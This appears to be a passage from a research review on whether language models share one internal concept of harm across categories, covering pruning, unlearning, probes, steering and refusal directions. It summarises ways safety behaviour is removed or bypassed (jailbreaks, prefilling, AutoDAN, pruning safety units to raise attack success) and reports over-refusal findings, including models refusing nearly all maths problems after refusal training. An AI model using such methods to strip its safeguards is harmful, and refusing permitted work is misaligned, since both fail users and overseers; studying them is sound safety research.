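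To test whether the selected weights are special even among those that support harmful answers, the researchers left the top set in place and pruned an equal number ranked just below it. This also made the models less harmful, but by less than pruning the top set did. The difference grew under stronger attacks and was largest in the Qwen models. Importance therefore declines gradually down the ranking, with the cutoff at 40,000 weights chosen for convenience, and the ability to write harmful answers is not confined to the weights above it.

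The trivia control tests whether the method can cleanly remove whatever behaviour it targets. The researchers scored a model's weights on its answers to 1,000 trivia questions, then pruned at many strengths. As trivia accuracy fell, the ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion. Pruning could remove harmful answers without removing trivia knowledge, but not the other way round. This asymmetry does not make harm unique, since Orgad accepted that other behaviours might also prove separable.

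None of these controls tests whether transfer between categories is specific to harm. Researchers could test this by building a second transfer matrix from harmless topics. For example, they could prune the weights a model uses to write gardening guides, while protecting those that matter for other tasks, and check whether its car repair guides get worse. If harmless topics transferred to each other as strongly as malware does to hate speech, the spillover between harm categories would be weak evidence for a concept of harm.

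### From shared weights to a shared concept

Pruning can show only that weights are necessary. To test whether they are also sufficient, researchers would need to strengthen the weights found from malware examples and check whether hate speech becomes more likely too. When someone at the talk asked about increasing the weights' values, Orgad had not tried it but expected it to have an effect.

Even the claim of necessity needs a qualification, because the pruned Llama apparently has other ways to produce harmful text, which a long enough prompt can bring into use. Orgad and colleagues also placed examples of harmful exchanges in the prompt before asking for a new harmful answer. With no examples, the pruned Llama had a StrongREJECT score of 0.001. With 16 examples it scored 0.245, slightly higher than the unpruned model's 0.218, and with 128 it scored 0.266, well below the unpruned model's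 0.458. The pruned Qwen models stayed below 0.05 throughout.

The protected set poses a more serious difficulty for the one-concept view. Malware answers and harmless coding tasks both require some knowledge of programming. If the Alpaca examples include such tasks, the weights that support programming will rank highly for harmless work and will not be pruned. The same applies to knowledge of ethnic groups, which both hate speech and harmless answers about history use. The method can remove only what distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones, and those distinguishing features are likely to be more similar across categories than the complete answers are.

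In the four-feature toy model, the spillover ratio was 0.5 because malware requests shared one of their two features with hate speech requests. If the intervention cannot change the malware feature, both responses change equally and the ratio rises to 1. A model could therefore have many category-specific mechanisms and still show almost complete transfer under this method.

The shared weights are also spread widely through the models. A language model processes text through a stack of blocks, each with its own weight matrices. Orgad and colleagues searched for the shortest run of consecutive blocks in which pruning had the same effect as pruning throughout the model. Five to seven blocks, or 11% to 16% of the stack, were enough for refusal. For harmful answers, the shortest run they found in Llama covered half of the model, and no run of up to half was enough in the Qwen models.

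This pattern fits some versions of the one-concept view better than others. If a model identified harm at a single point and used the result to write every harmful answer, pruning a few consecutive blocks should stop it from writing them. Refusal seems to depend on such a bottleneck, but writing harmful answers seems to depend more on a large number of small contributions, many of them shared by several harm categories.

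The version of this work listed by ICLR is titled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism*, and the one listed by ICML is titled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*. The current title instead describes the mechanism as "shared across harm types". "Shared" is safer than "unified" because two categories can share important weights without depending on one unified concept.

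The remaining weakness is that the harmful and harmless answers differ in authorship as well as in harmfulness. A copy of the same model with its refusal disabled wrote all the harmful answers used for pruning, whatever their category, in response to AdvBench requests. The harmless answers were Alpaca's original responses, which the model did not write. Pruning left ordinary answers largely intact, so it did not remove the model's style in general. But it could have removed a style that the model uses only when it complies with requests it would normally refuse.

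Many of the answers also share a format. AdvBench prompts are often requests for instructions, scripts or guides, and in the sample answers that Orgad and colleagues print, the guides to spreading fake news and to poisoning someone are both written as numbered steps. Weights that support this format could be important for answers about both malware and physical harm.

Some evidence suggests that the pruning was partly specific to AdvBench. On the 100 AdvBench requests kept for tuning, it could cut Llama's score under the stronger attack by 82% while lowering trivia accuracy by no more than 0.05. On HEx-PHI, the score fell by only 48%, from 0.67 to 0.35. Part of this gap may exist because the researchers chose the pruning strength that worked best on the AdvBench requests. But some of it may be due to differences between the two collections, and a general concept of harm should not depend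 much on which collection a request comes from.

The best evidence that pruning removed more than the format of harmful answers comes from an attempt to undo it. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful examples, then used prefilling to elicit more harmful answers. The models' answers regained the numbered steps and the right vocabulary, but often lacked the substance. When asked for a tool to generate fake reviews, the unpruned Llama produced a full technical specification, while the pruned one produced a name and a one-sentence description.

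A judge model rated how useful each answer would be to a malicious user on a scale from 1 to 10. The median rating was 9 for each of the three unpruned models, and pruning lowered the ratings for all of them. If the pruned weights had supported only the format, restoring the format should have restored the usefulness, so the weights may also have supported the content. But 30 examples may be enough to teach any damaged model how a harmful answer looks without being enough to repair its content. Pruning the next-ranked weights instead and fine-tuning on the same 30 examples would help distinguish these explanations.

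## The view that shared surface cues explain the spillover

Pruning may have removed a style of answer rather than a concept of harm, and the same suspicion applies to other interventions. The surface-cue view extends this suspicion to spillover in general.

Li and Kim (2024) proposed a precursor to this view in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*. They argued that safety training teaches a model little more than whether to fulfill or refuse a request, plus a few stock refusals. They reasoned that an unsafe model that can carry out a malicious request already has the necessary knowledge, so training only has to redirect the model. To support this, they removed 1.3% of the computing units in Llama-2-7B-Chat, those tied to safety but not to general ability. Attacks then succeeded 66% of the time on average, up from 10%, while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by little more than one percentage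 point.

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a test set with ten harm categories. Of the model's 91 refusals, 87 began with "I'm sorry, but I". If requests in all categories lead to the same few words, training that makes those words more likely in response to malware requests could easily make them more likely in response to hate speech requests too. But Li and Kim's hypothesis doesn't explain how a model decides when to use them. The decision could depend on the harm in a request, as the one-concept view holds, or on the request's wording.

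### Unlearning a hundred harmful answers

Much of the case for surface cues comes from work on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a safety-trained model into answering harmful requests. Jailbreaks differ greatly, but the answers they elicit are often alike. In *Safe Unlearning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) therefore trained models to avoid harmful answers, instead of only teaching them to recognise harmful prompts.

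They started with 100 harmful requests and no jailbreaks. For each request they collected one refusal and five varied harmful answers, which they took from a model without safety training. They also mixed in 500 harmless requests with helpful answers. The training loss has three parts:

*L* = *L*(helpful) + *θL*(refusal) + *αL*(harmful)

The first two terms make helpful answers and refusals more probable, and *θ* and *α* set the balance between the terms. The third makes the harmful answers less probable. For each harmful answer it is

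*L*(harmful) = −log *σ*(−*β* log [*p*(answer | request) ÷ *p*₀(answer | request)])

Here *p* is the answer's probability under the model in training, and *p*₀ is its probability under the original model. The function *σ* converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how sharply the loss responds. The loss approaches zero as the answer becomes less probable than it was originally.

The strength of the push against an answer is proportional to *βp*^*β* ÷ (*p*^*β* + *p*₀^*β*), where *p* is the answer's current probability and *p*₀ is its probability before training. With *β* = 1, this expression starts at 0.5 and drops to about 0.01 once the answer is a hundredth as probable as before. Gradient ascent, a simpler method, doesn't weaken its push in this way, and it made the models produce repetitive nonsense. Without the refusal term, models responded to harmful requests with strings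 such as "useruseruser".

The researchers later expanded the work in *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (NeurIPS 2025), training on 100 HarmBench requests and testing on another 100. On the unseen requests, jailbreaks written by people succeeded 67.8% of the time against the original Llama-3.1 and 0.8% of the time after unlearning. Ordinary refusal training, which omits the third term of the loss, reduced the rate only to 54.3%. Results were similar for Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters, where these jailbreaks succeeded at most 0.6% of the time after unlearning and 23% to 40% of the time after refusal training.

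The limited effect of refusal training on jailbroken requests is some evidence for surface cues. In the 2024 experiments, the training cut the success rate of unseen harmful requests against the model Vicuna from 7% to 1% when they were plainly worded, but only from 82.6% to 68.6% when they were jailbroken. A jailbreak changes the wording around a request but not the harm, so a model that refused because of the harm should have refused the jailbroken versions too. However, the model may have recognised the harm and still failed to refuse, since recognising harm and refusing are separate abilities.

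### How the unlearning spread

Zhang and colleagues used perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token, to measure how improbable unseen harmful answers were under each model. A perplexity of 3.4 means the uncertainty about each token is, on average, the same as in a choice between 3.4 equally likely tokens. The table gives their 2024 results for Vicuna on 100 requests from the GPTFuzzer collection.

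| Training | Jailbreak success on unseen requests | Perplexity of unseen harmful answers | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 3.4 | 8.0% |
| Refusal training | 68.6% | 3.8 | 30.0% |
| DPO | 11.9% | 1,300 | 37.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 4.4% | 110,000 | 24.0% |

Refusal training left the harmful answers almost as probable as before. The two methods that penalised those answers made them very improbable and stopped most jailbreaks.

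The last perplexity is above 32,000, which is what a model would have if it gave every token in Vicuna's 32,000-token vocabulary equal probability. The unlearned model gave harmful answers a lower probability than that, so it had learned to avoid them. It had never seen these answers, so it must have detected something they shared with the training answers.

A stock opening is too short to account for the whole effect. After unlearning, the probability of "Here" at the start of "Here are a few methods" fell from 0.322 to 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ in an answer about poisoning. If the probabilities of five tokens in a 200-token answer fell this far and the rest stayed the same, the answer's perplexity would rise only from 3.4 to about 7. Most of the increase must therefore come from the body of the answers. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an answer to an unseen question about sneaking into a film.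 The unlearned model gave low probabilities to nearly all the specific suggestions, including a fake ID, which had appeared in training, and a fake camera, which had not.

The shared feature could still be writing style. The same uncensored model, a version of Llama 3, wrote both the harmful answers used in training and those used to measure perplexity. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 wrote the helpful answers that training made more probable. A model could lower its loss by avoiding the Llama model's style and imitating GPT-4's, which would raise its perplexity on new harmful answers from the Llama model. This is less of a problem for the jailbreak results, because the tested model writes its own answers.

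Zhang and colleagues suggest, among other explanations for the spread, that models represent harmful answers to different questions in similar ways. The researchers took the activation at the end of each answer, left out the request so that its wording could not affect the result, and plotted the activations in two dimensions. Harmful and harmless answers formed separate clusters. But the harmless answers were responses to harmless questions, so the two groups differed in topic as well as harm.

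Other proposed explanations concern the text of the answers. Answers to different harmful requests recommend some of the same steps, such as wearing a disguise or blending into a crowd, and open with stock phrases such as "Here's a plan". Making these steps and phrases less likely after one harmful request would also make them less likely after others.

However, the stock phrases do not work as simple triggers. For an unseen question about throwing a friend's phone into a river, the probability of "Here" in "Here are a few ways" fell from 0.420 to 10⁻¹¹. For a harmless question about Christmas traditions, the probability of "Here" in a very similar phrase barely changed, from 0.950 to 0.934. The model had learned to avoid the phrase in some contexts but not others, and it may have distinguished them by harm or by a cue in the earlier text.

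### Whether the effect crossed categories

*From Theft to Bomb-Making* splits the HarmBench requests at random, so most kinds of harm in the test set probably appear in the training set too. No run leaves a whole category out of training and then tests on it. The closest is a test on AIR-Bench, a collection of harmful prompts in 16 categories, but the model had still unlearned a mixture of harms. The experiments show that unlearning a small, mixed sample of harmful answers is enough to change behaviour on many other requests, but they can't show that unlearning malware answers alone would change responses to hateful requests. The pruning experiments, which excluded requests belonging to both categories, provide stronger evidence on this point.

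If unlearning spreads through wording, as the surface-cue view holds, it should also make models refuse harmless prompts that contain alarming words. In the 2025 experiments, refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 4.0% to 29.6%, as the view predicts.

Other training methods weaken this evidence. In the Vicuna results, refusal training increased over-refusal more than Safe Unlearning did, though it gave far less protection against jailbreaks. Both methods include the refusal term, which could have caused the over-refusal without contributing much to the protection. Zhang and colleagues also tested Circuit Breaker, a method that disrupts a model's internal activations when it begins to produce harmful text. Its effect also spread to unseen requests, but the trained model refused only 5.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Circuit Breaker often produces gibberish, so counting refusals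 could miss some of the damage it does to harmless answers. Even so, wide protection does not seem to require over-refusal.

The unlearned model also continued to answer 97% of harmless questions related to the harmful knowledge. GPT-4o wrote each question from a harmful request and its answer. The sample question for a guide to distributing malware is how to test and distribute a program, and the one for insider trading is what a VPN is used for. These results suggest that the model retained the subject matter, but they are weaker evidence about wording and format, because a short factual question about VPNs looks nothing like a request for help with a crime.

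The requests that resisted unlearning may be more informative. Zhang and colleagues had less success with open-ended requests, including hateful ones. Their example asks for a persuasive article claiming that people exaggerated the death toll of the Armenian genocide for political reasons. Two answers to a request for bomb-making instructions contained largely the same materials and steps, while two versions of the article used different arguments. The article also lacks the numbered steps and eager opening of a typical criminal guide, so if the effect spread through format, unlearning guides would not affect it. A general concept of harm should have covered both the guides and the article. However, this comparison rests on one pair of answers to each request, and the same result would be expected if the effect spread through shared knowledge.

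### What refusals become attached to

More recent experiments vary the wording of refusal training directly. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, asked whether a model trained to refuse harmful requests also learns to refuse their harmless parts. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep the rest. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and retrieving documents.

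A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of the cleaned requests. After the researchers trained it on a mixture of refusals and harmless examples, with refusals making up 20% of the weight in the loss, it refused 71.4%. Three successive rewrites, each less similar to the original, lowered this to 70.6%, 64.3% and 45.4%. Light rephrasing made almost no difference, so the model was not relying on exact wording. It had apparently learned to refuse requests about similar events and objects.

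The same kind of training also made a model refuse requests that did not resemble anything harmful. When Xue and colleagues used about 22,000 Alpaca tasks as the harmless examples, the model refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems and 99.1% of database queries, up from less than 1% of each. Neither harm nor alarming words can explain this. The model had become inclined to refuse almost anything unlike an Alpaca task, and a transfer matrix for such a model would show high refusal rates everywhere.

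Their remedy also tests the surface-cue view. They replaced the Alpaca tasks with 248 harmless examples built from the cleaned requests, so the model had to answer prompts that shared most of their content with the ones it refused. Its refusal rate on mathematics problems fell to 1.0%, but it still complied with only 2.1% of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, compared with 84.6% before any safety training. If its refusals had depended entirely on the harmless features of the training requests, they should have mostly disappeared once those features stopped predicting refusal.

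Alarming words probably continued to influence the model, because it still refused 59% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard set, which resemble harmful ones. The training requests also covered several kinds of harm, so the continued refusals across HEx-PHI are not evidence that refusal transferred from one category to another. They do suggest that the choice of harmless examples affects how much a model relies on surface cues.

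The form of the refusals also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates a typical refusal into a stock statement that the model can't help and a rationale explaining why. The researchers took 256 harmful training requests and added the stock statement only to the roughly 51 responses whose requests contained a chosen keyword. They did this separately for five keywords and tested each trained model on 50 harmless prompts that sounded harmful and contained its keyword. Regular refusal wording and its association with particular words both affected how often models refused harmless prompts.

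In a manual inspection, models trained on rationales alone relied on meaningful parts of the request in over 97% of cases. When training also included the stock refusal statement, about 90% of cases involved cues less related to the content. Some of the dependence on surface cues may therefore come from opening every refusal the same way. Spillover measured in a model with uniform refusals may not predict spillover in one trained to give reasons for its refusals.

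### Cues that classifiers can use

Simple classifiers called probes can separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly using a model's activations, and researchers often take this as evidence that the model represents harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that a classifier using only counts of words and short phrases did nearly as well. On new prompts from the collections used for training, it was usually more than 95% accurate, compared with more than 98% for the probes.

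They then replaced the harmful content of the prompts but kept the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B's activations, with AdvBench as the harmful examples and Alpaca as the harmless ones, labelled only 20.6% of these altered prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased them to remove the original structure, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The prompts were equally harmless in both versions, so the probe had been responding mostly to sentence patterns. Probes also labelled 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts as harmful, which suggests they also relied on alarming words.

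Probes also made the opposite error, missing harmful prompts from an unfamiliar collection. In the largest Llama model, a probe trained on a set of forbidden questions and on Alpaca tasks classified only 0.4% of AdvBench requests as harmful. AdvBench requests are often phrased as instructions, like Alpaca tasks, which could explain the mistake. In both cases, sentence form reliably indicated harm in the probe's training data. A probe can rely on sentence form even if the model also represents harm, so the result undermines the probes as evidence of a harm concept but does not show that the model lacks one.

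This problem adds to the doubts about the nearly one-dimensional harm probes of Shah and colleagues. The 55 probes shared a baseline, and each had only ten harmful and ten harmless prompts, which gave little information for separating harm from surface differences between the two collections.

The words that activated the probes suggest that the probes respond to some of these habits. Shah and colleagues applied the probes to ordinary web text and listed the ten highest-scoring words for several subcategories. The list for weapons includes "terrorism", but also "Halifax", "Fairfield", "spokesman" and "the". The list for data theft, taken from a different layer, is the same except that "hardware" replaces "terrorism". Both probes respond to words like "Halifax", so they are similar for reasons unrelated to the harm in weapons and data theft.

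The remaining differences between the probes do not follow the harm categories either. Shah and colleagues grouped the probes by similarity and compared the groups with CatQA's eleven categories using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The index averaged 0.0003 across layers and peaked at 0.072, so probes for different kinds of hate speech were no more likely than chance to be grouped together. After the researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations, newly trained probes still had an accuracy of about 0.87, compared with 0.90 before. The activations evidently contained more than one way to distinguish the prompts, even though nearly all the original probes used the same one.

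That common direction still has some influence on Llama's behaviour. Steering the model away from it reduced the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, from 94% to 50%. The same steering had no effect on Qwen2, where AutoDAN succeeded every time. A direction for criminal-sounding questions could have the same effect on Llama as one for harm, so the result doesn't show which of the two the direction represents.

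Results are very different when classifiers distinguish harmful prompts from each other. Howard and colleagues trained a classifier on Qwen2.5-7B's activations to identify ten kinds of harm, using 10,583 harmful prompts and no harmless ones. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random prompt from a category above a random prompt from outside that category. On new prompts, the average was 0.903 with activations from the first of the model's 28 blocks and 0.937 with those from the best block. Shuffling the labels reduced the best block's score to 0.497, about chance.

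The first block has done very little processing, so its success at separating the categories probably reflects vocabulary. Requests about drugs mention drugs, and hateful requests mention groups of people. Later blocks improve the separation only modestly. This supports part of the surface-cue view, since an intervention could distinguish or confuse categories from words alone. But spillover depends on what the categories share, and this evidence is about what separates them. Shah and colleagues' probes could use any feature common to CatQA's questions, whereas Howard and colleagues' classifier could use only features that varied between harmful prompts. This difference largely explains why the categories look nearly identical in one result and distinct in the other.

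An informal analysis on an online forum applies the surface-cue view to the refusal direction itself, arguing that this direction measures how closely a sentence resembles a typical instruction. The analysis uses 20 sets of four sentences, each with a harmful and a harmless version of both a command and a statement. For instance, two commands to write a tutorial differ only in whether they say "bomb" or "candle". Across nine small models, whether a sentence was a command or a statement accounted for much more of the variation than whether its content was harmful.

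This result gives little reason to think that refusal ignores content. The direction came from pairs of stock replies such as "I can't" and "Of course", whereas the usual refusal direction comes from harmful and harmless requests. The analysis also averaged activations over the whole sentence. This biased the comparison towards sentence form, because turning a command into a statement changes most of the sentence, while replacing "bomb" with "candle" changes one word.

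### When a shared step is more than a cue

The main reply to the surface-cue view is that different crimes share steps. Zhang and colleagues' training set includes a plan to steal from a charity by disguising oneself and blending in with the staff. An unseen answer about robbing someone at a cash machine also advises the robber to blend in. The probability of that advice fell from 0.941 to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ after unlearning. Avoiding recognition is part of how both crimes work, so the shared advice is hard to dismiss as a quirk of phrasing, unlike "Here are a few methods", which contributes nothing to the harm.

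A model also doesn't need a general concept of harm to learn the steps that different crimes share. It could learn that advice on evading the police tends to follow requests about theft, fraud and malware, without representing what makes any of them wrong. Unlearning would then spread between crimes that use similar methods and have less effect on hate speech, where concealment usually doesn't matter. The genocide article's resistance is as consistent with this account as with one based on numbered lists.

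Researchers would have to put the same steps in a harmless context to separate the possibilities. Blending into a crowd is reasonable advice for a store detective, and a disguise is useful to an actor. If an unlearned model also avoided the advice in these cases, the words or the step itself would be responsible. If it avoided the advice only when someone wanted to commit a crime, it would have to be using the purpose of the request or something closely correlated with it.

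The evidence on context is mixed. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied harmfulness and alarming wording separately and found that refusals depended more on harmfulness, though both mattered. But unlearning may be worse than refusal at distinguishing harm from surface cues. *ConceptGuard* (2026) tested whether unlearning methods can suppress harmful uses of a concept while preserving benign ones, and found that current methods did not improve this separation. Ordinary safety training, with generic refusals of the harmful prompts, scored better than every unlearning method in the two models where the researchers compared them. Unlearning may therefore spread between categories more because they share subject matter than because they share harm.

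A retain set made of close counterparts could reduce this problem. *RepSelect* (2026) unlearns only one BeaverTails category, animal abuse, using 371 harmful examples. For each one, the researchers wrote a harmless twin that changes the harmful concept but keeps the surrounding text, for example replacing "torture" with "nurture". Training keeps the model's behaviour on the twins unchanged, so the model can't make the harmful answers less likely just by avoiding their topic or style.

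They chose animal abuse because harmful answers about it need no specialist knowledge, which makes it easier to separate a model's tendency to produce harmful text from its ability to do so. They mainly measure new examples of animal abuse, but the same design could also test spillover. Researchers could unlearn animal abuse with its twins held fixed, then measure harmful answers about malware and hate speech. Substantial spillover would be hard to attribute to format or style, since the twins share both with the unlearned answers.

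## The view that there is a shared core with category-specific parts

Comparing harmful requests with closely matched harmless ones can help rule out format and style as the source of spillover, but the remaining spillover may not come from a single concept. On the shared-core view, only part of what a model learns about malware also applies to hate speech. This view can accommodate both the broad effects of pruning and the resistance of some requests to unlearning, which also makes it hard to disprove. The most useful evidence is therefore about whether the category-specific parts do anything that the core does not.

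### Subtracting general harm

Park and colleagues tried to isolate the two components in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each of CatQA's 11 categories, they assembled 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, 20 from each subcategory. One pair consists of a request for a plan to grow illegal cannabis indoors at scale and the same request for heirloom tomatoes. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. They also assembled a twelfth set of 100 pairs, drawn about equally from all the categories.

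Each category has its own baseline, and its harm vector *v* is the harmful mean minus the harmless mean at the last token of the user's request. The same subtraction on the twelfth set gives a general harm vector.

The category residual is what remains of *v* after its overlap with the general harm vector is gone:

residual = *v* − (*v* · *u*)*u*

Here *u* is the general harm vector scaled to length 1. In an invented two-dimensional example, *u* is (1, 0) and the hate speech vector is (1.6, 1.2). The overlap is (1.6, 0), which leaves a residual of (0, 1.2). The residual is always at right angles to the general harm vector. Park and colleagues repeat the calculation at every layer.

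In this procedure, the general harm vector is roughly the mean of the 11 category vectors, so the residuals must roughly add up to zero. A residual can therefore contain a feature that several categories share. For example, if hate speech and adult content shared a feature that the other categories lacked, averaging would dilute it, and much of it would remain in both residuals.

### What the residuals do

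Park and colleagues ran two steering tests. In the first, they reused Zhao and colleagues' question about whether a harmless instruction could cause harm, added a residual to the activations for the instruction, and counted how often the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". In the second, they gave the model the instruction directly, added the residual throughout the prompt, and counted refusals. Both tests used 100 everyday tasks from Alpaca, excluding any that the model refused without steering.

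The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects on harm judgements in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and the other five, including malware and fraud, had little effect. All the residuals in a given model had the same length, so the weak ones serve as a control, showing that a push of that size does not by itself make a request seem harmful. Park and colleagues conclude that these residuals mostly represent the topic of the category.

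The result is also limited because the vectors were rescaled to equal length. Steering with them shows what kind of information a direction carries, but not how much of the category's natural signal lies along it. A hate speech vector could be almost parallel to the general harm vector, and its small residual could still have a strong effect after rescaling.

The categories had much the same order in every model. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

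| Models compared | Effect on harm judgements | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

Three companies trained these models, so the agreement on harm judgements probably does not come from the quirks of one company's safety data. It could still come from the prompts, which followed the same design for each model. A second set of 100 Alpaca tasks gave similar results, but this tested only the harmless instructions that the researchers steered, not the pairs that produced the residuals.

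Surface cues could still explain the strong residuals, because the prompt pairs are matched for topic and sentence form but not for alarming vocabulary. The sample hate speech prompt is a request for a post mocking an ethnic group as "subhuman", while its partner is a request for one celebrating the group's contributions. A residual that represented hostile language could make a harmless request look harmful without representing any concept of hatred. The sample malware prompts differ mainly in whether the program deletes files or backs them up. Perhaps hateful and explicit text is recognisable from its wording, while malware and fraud depend more on purpose, which the general harm vector already captures.

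Harm judgements and refusals usually rose together, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 between the two tests within each model. But in Qwen, the hate residual raised harm judgements by 60.6 percentage points and caused refusals of only 1.0% of harmless requests, while the illegal activity residual raised harm judgements by 5.1 points and caused refusals of 7.1%. Someone looking only at the matrix of refusals could therefore conclude that hate speech has no distinctive component in Qwen, although the matrix of harm judgements showed a large one. Errors in phrase matching are unlikely to explain a gap this large unless Qwen was refusing in unusual language.

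### How a part can feed the core

A residual has no overlap with general harm at the layer where researchers add it, but it can still increase general harm later. Each layer of a language model reads the current activation, computes something from it, and adds the result. Suppose an activation has two components, *g* for general harm and *s* for hate speech, and the next layer computes

new *g* = *g* + 0.5*s*

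Adding 2 to *s* leaves *g* unchanged at first because the two directions are at right angles. After the next layer, *g* has risen by 1 because the model uses *s* to compute it.

Park and colleagues added a residual to a harmless prompt's last token at one layer, then measured the cosine between the activation and the general harm vector at every later layer. Most residuals raised the cosine more than random directions that were also at right angles to the general harm vector. The increase was usually largest when they intervened in the middle or later layers, and it grew with the strength of the intervention.

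Other evidence fits this view. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) followed harmful prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and found almost no alignment with the harm direction in roughly the first eight layers, then a steady rise through the middle layers. The model may therefore build a general harm signal from more specific information. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that intervening on one refusal direction can change how strongly a model represents another, even when the two are at right angles. It proposes a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that intervening on either direction leave the representation of the other unchanged throughout the network. Most of the category residuals would fail this standard with respect to general harm.

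The core and the parts may therefore be successive stages of one computation rather than separate components. If the hate residual makes a request seem harmful only because later layers convert it into general harm, then it is an input to a general concept, not a second kind of harmfulness. Researchers could test this by adding the hate residual while ablating the general harm vector at every later layer. If the model still answered "Certainly", the hate component would have its own effect.

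Conversion into general harm may not explain all the results. Most residuals increased alignment with general harm, but five of them barely changed harm judgements. The increase may have been too small to matter in those cases, since the two experiments used different scales of intervention.

If this account is right, the amount of spillover also depends on where researchers intervene. Removing a hate speech feature in an early layer could affect only hate speech, even if the model later uses that feature to compute general harm. Removing the general signal in a late layer could affect every category. So two experiments on the same model and pair of categories could give quite different spillover ratios.

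### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues looked for a shared core and category-specific parts in refusal rather than in harm. For each of 11 kinds of refusal, they computed a direction from the model's activations at the end of 32 prompts that should be declined and 32 harmless ones. Directions from different samples of the same kind had an average cosine similarity above 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between kinds.

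Those typical values are still weak evidence for a shared core, because most of the directions have a common baseline. The extremes are more informative, because the baseline alone is unlikely to produce both of them. The directions for hate speech and assistance with crime have a cosine of 0.92, while a general safety direction and the direction for incomplete questions have a cosine of only 0.13.

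The first figure may partly reflect the prompts' format, because both sets come from the same collection, SorryBench. But the two directions also have cosines of 0.88 and 0.89 with a safety direction from another collection, CoCoNot, so the directions for refusing different harms appear to be nearly parallel in Gemma by the time it responds. The more distinct directions mostly belong to refusals unrelated to harm, such as refusals to answer questions with missing information. This is better evidence for a shared core with specific parts across reasons for refusing than across categories of harm.

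Despite these differences, steering along any of the directions affected Gemma's refusal rate similarly. At the lowest strength, Gemma refused 89% to 97% of harmful prompts and 20% to 29% of harmless ones, depending on the direction. At the highest, it refused nearly every prompt. Joad and colleagues therefore describe the directions as a single control that trades refusal against over-refusal.

Results at the highest strength must be similar, because all directions that make a model refuse everything have the same trade-off. Refusals of harmful prompts were also close to the maximum throughout, which makes it hard to tell whether one direction picks out harmful requests better than another.

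The choice of direction had a clearer effect on the reasons Gemma gave for refusing. When the researchers used a direction computed from requests that treat the model as a person, all its refusals cited its nature or abilities. With the hate speech direction, 72% cited safety or ethics. To test whether the reasons simply followed the topic, the researchers rewrote safety prompts as requests on the same subjects that were beyond the model's abilities, then recomputed the direction. Refusals citing the model's abilities rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six rewritings of this kind had no such effect, so topic and reason are only partly separable.

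The ablation results are harder to interpret. Removing the hate speech direction from Gemma overturned 0.4% of refusals in a test set covering all 11 kinds. It left almost all safety refusals intact too, so the result does not show that the direction is specific to hate speech. The direction may be a poor one to ablate. In the main results, a direction built from an even mixture of all 11 kinds is reported to overturn 81% of refusals. But in the detailed results, even mixtures average 46%, and the 81% figure belongs to the best of five directions built from short questions that Gemma had refused crisply. The choice of prompts evidently matters a great deal, so these figures are weaker evidence for a common core.

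### Features shared between refusals

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for components that the directions share. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and researchers try to interpret the feature by looking at the prompts that activate it. The autoencoders for Gemma have 16,384 features per layer.

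The researchers scored every feature separately for each kind of refusal:

score = share of refused prompts that activate it − share of answered harmless prompts that activate it

A feature active for 70% of refused hate speech requests and 10% of answered harmless ones would score 0.6. Steering with the average direction of the ten highest-scoring features increased both refusal and over-refusal, much as the original directions had. Steering with random features had weaker and less regular effects.

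Joad and colleagues then listed the 1,000 highest-scoring features for each of the 11 kinds. In the layer used for steering, 893 features appeared on every list, and the lists together contained only about 1,170 different features. They interpret this as a reusable core with a specialised tail.

The overlap is far greater than chance would produce, but the lists are long. A sparse autoencoder activates few features at any one token, and the token used here is always the same piece of formatting. A list of a thousand features might include most of the features that are ever active at that token. If so, the lists would overlap regardless of what the model was refusing. Lists built from unrelated harmless topics would be a fairer baseline.

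The very highest-scoring features are more suggestive. GPT-4 labelled each one from the prompts that activated it most strongly. Some recurred across the datasets, including one labelled as requests for harmful content. Others appeared only in particular kinds of refusal, such as a feature for ridicule and harassment in hate speech refusals and one for how-to questions in crime refusals.

However, the labels depended on which prompts GPT-4 was given. It linked one feature to missing attachments when given prompts of every kind, but to malware and doxxing when given only requests for help with crimes. The feature could be general and look specific only because of the prompts chosen, or it could have several unrelated uses. The distinction between core and tail is less clear for features like this.

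### The same pattern in an untrained model

If the core and the parts are learned concepts, they should develop during training. In an informal report, Maruyama and Pace tracked seven harm categories from BeaverTails across 39 saved versions of OLMo-3, from the untrained network to the finished chatbot. In each version, they computed a direction for each category from 1,000 harmful prompts and compared it with a general direction pooled across all seven.

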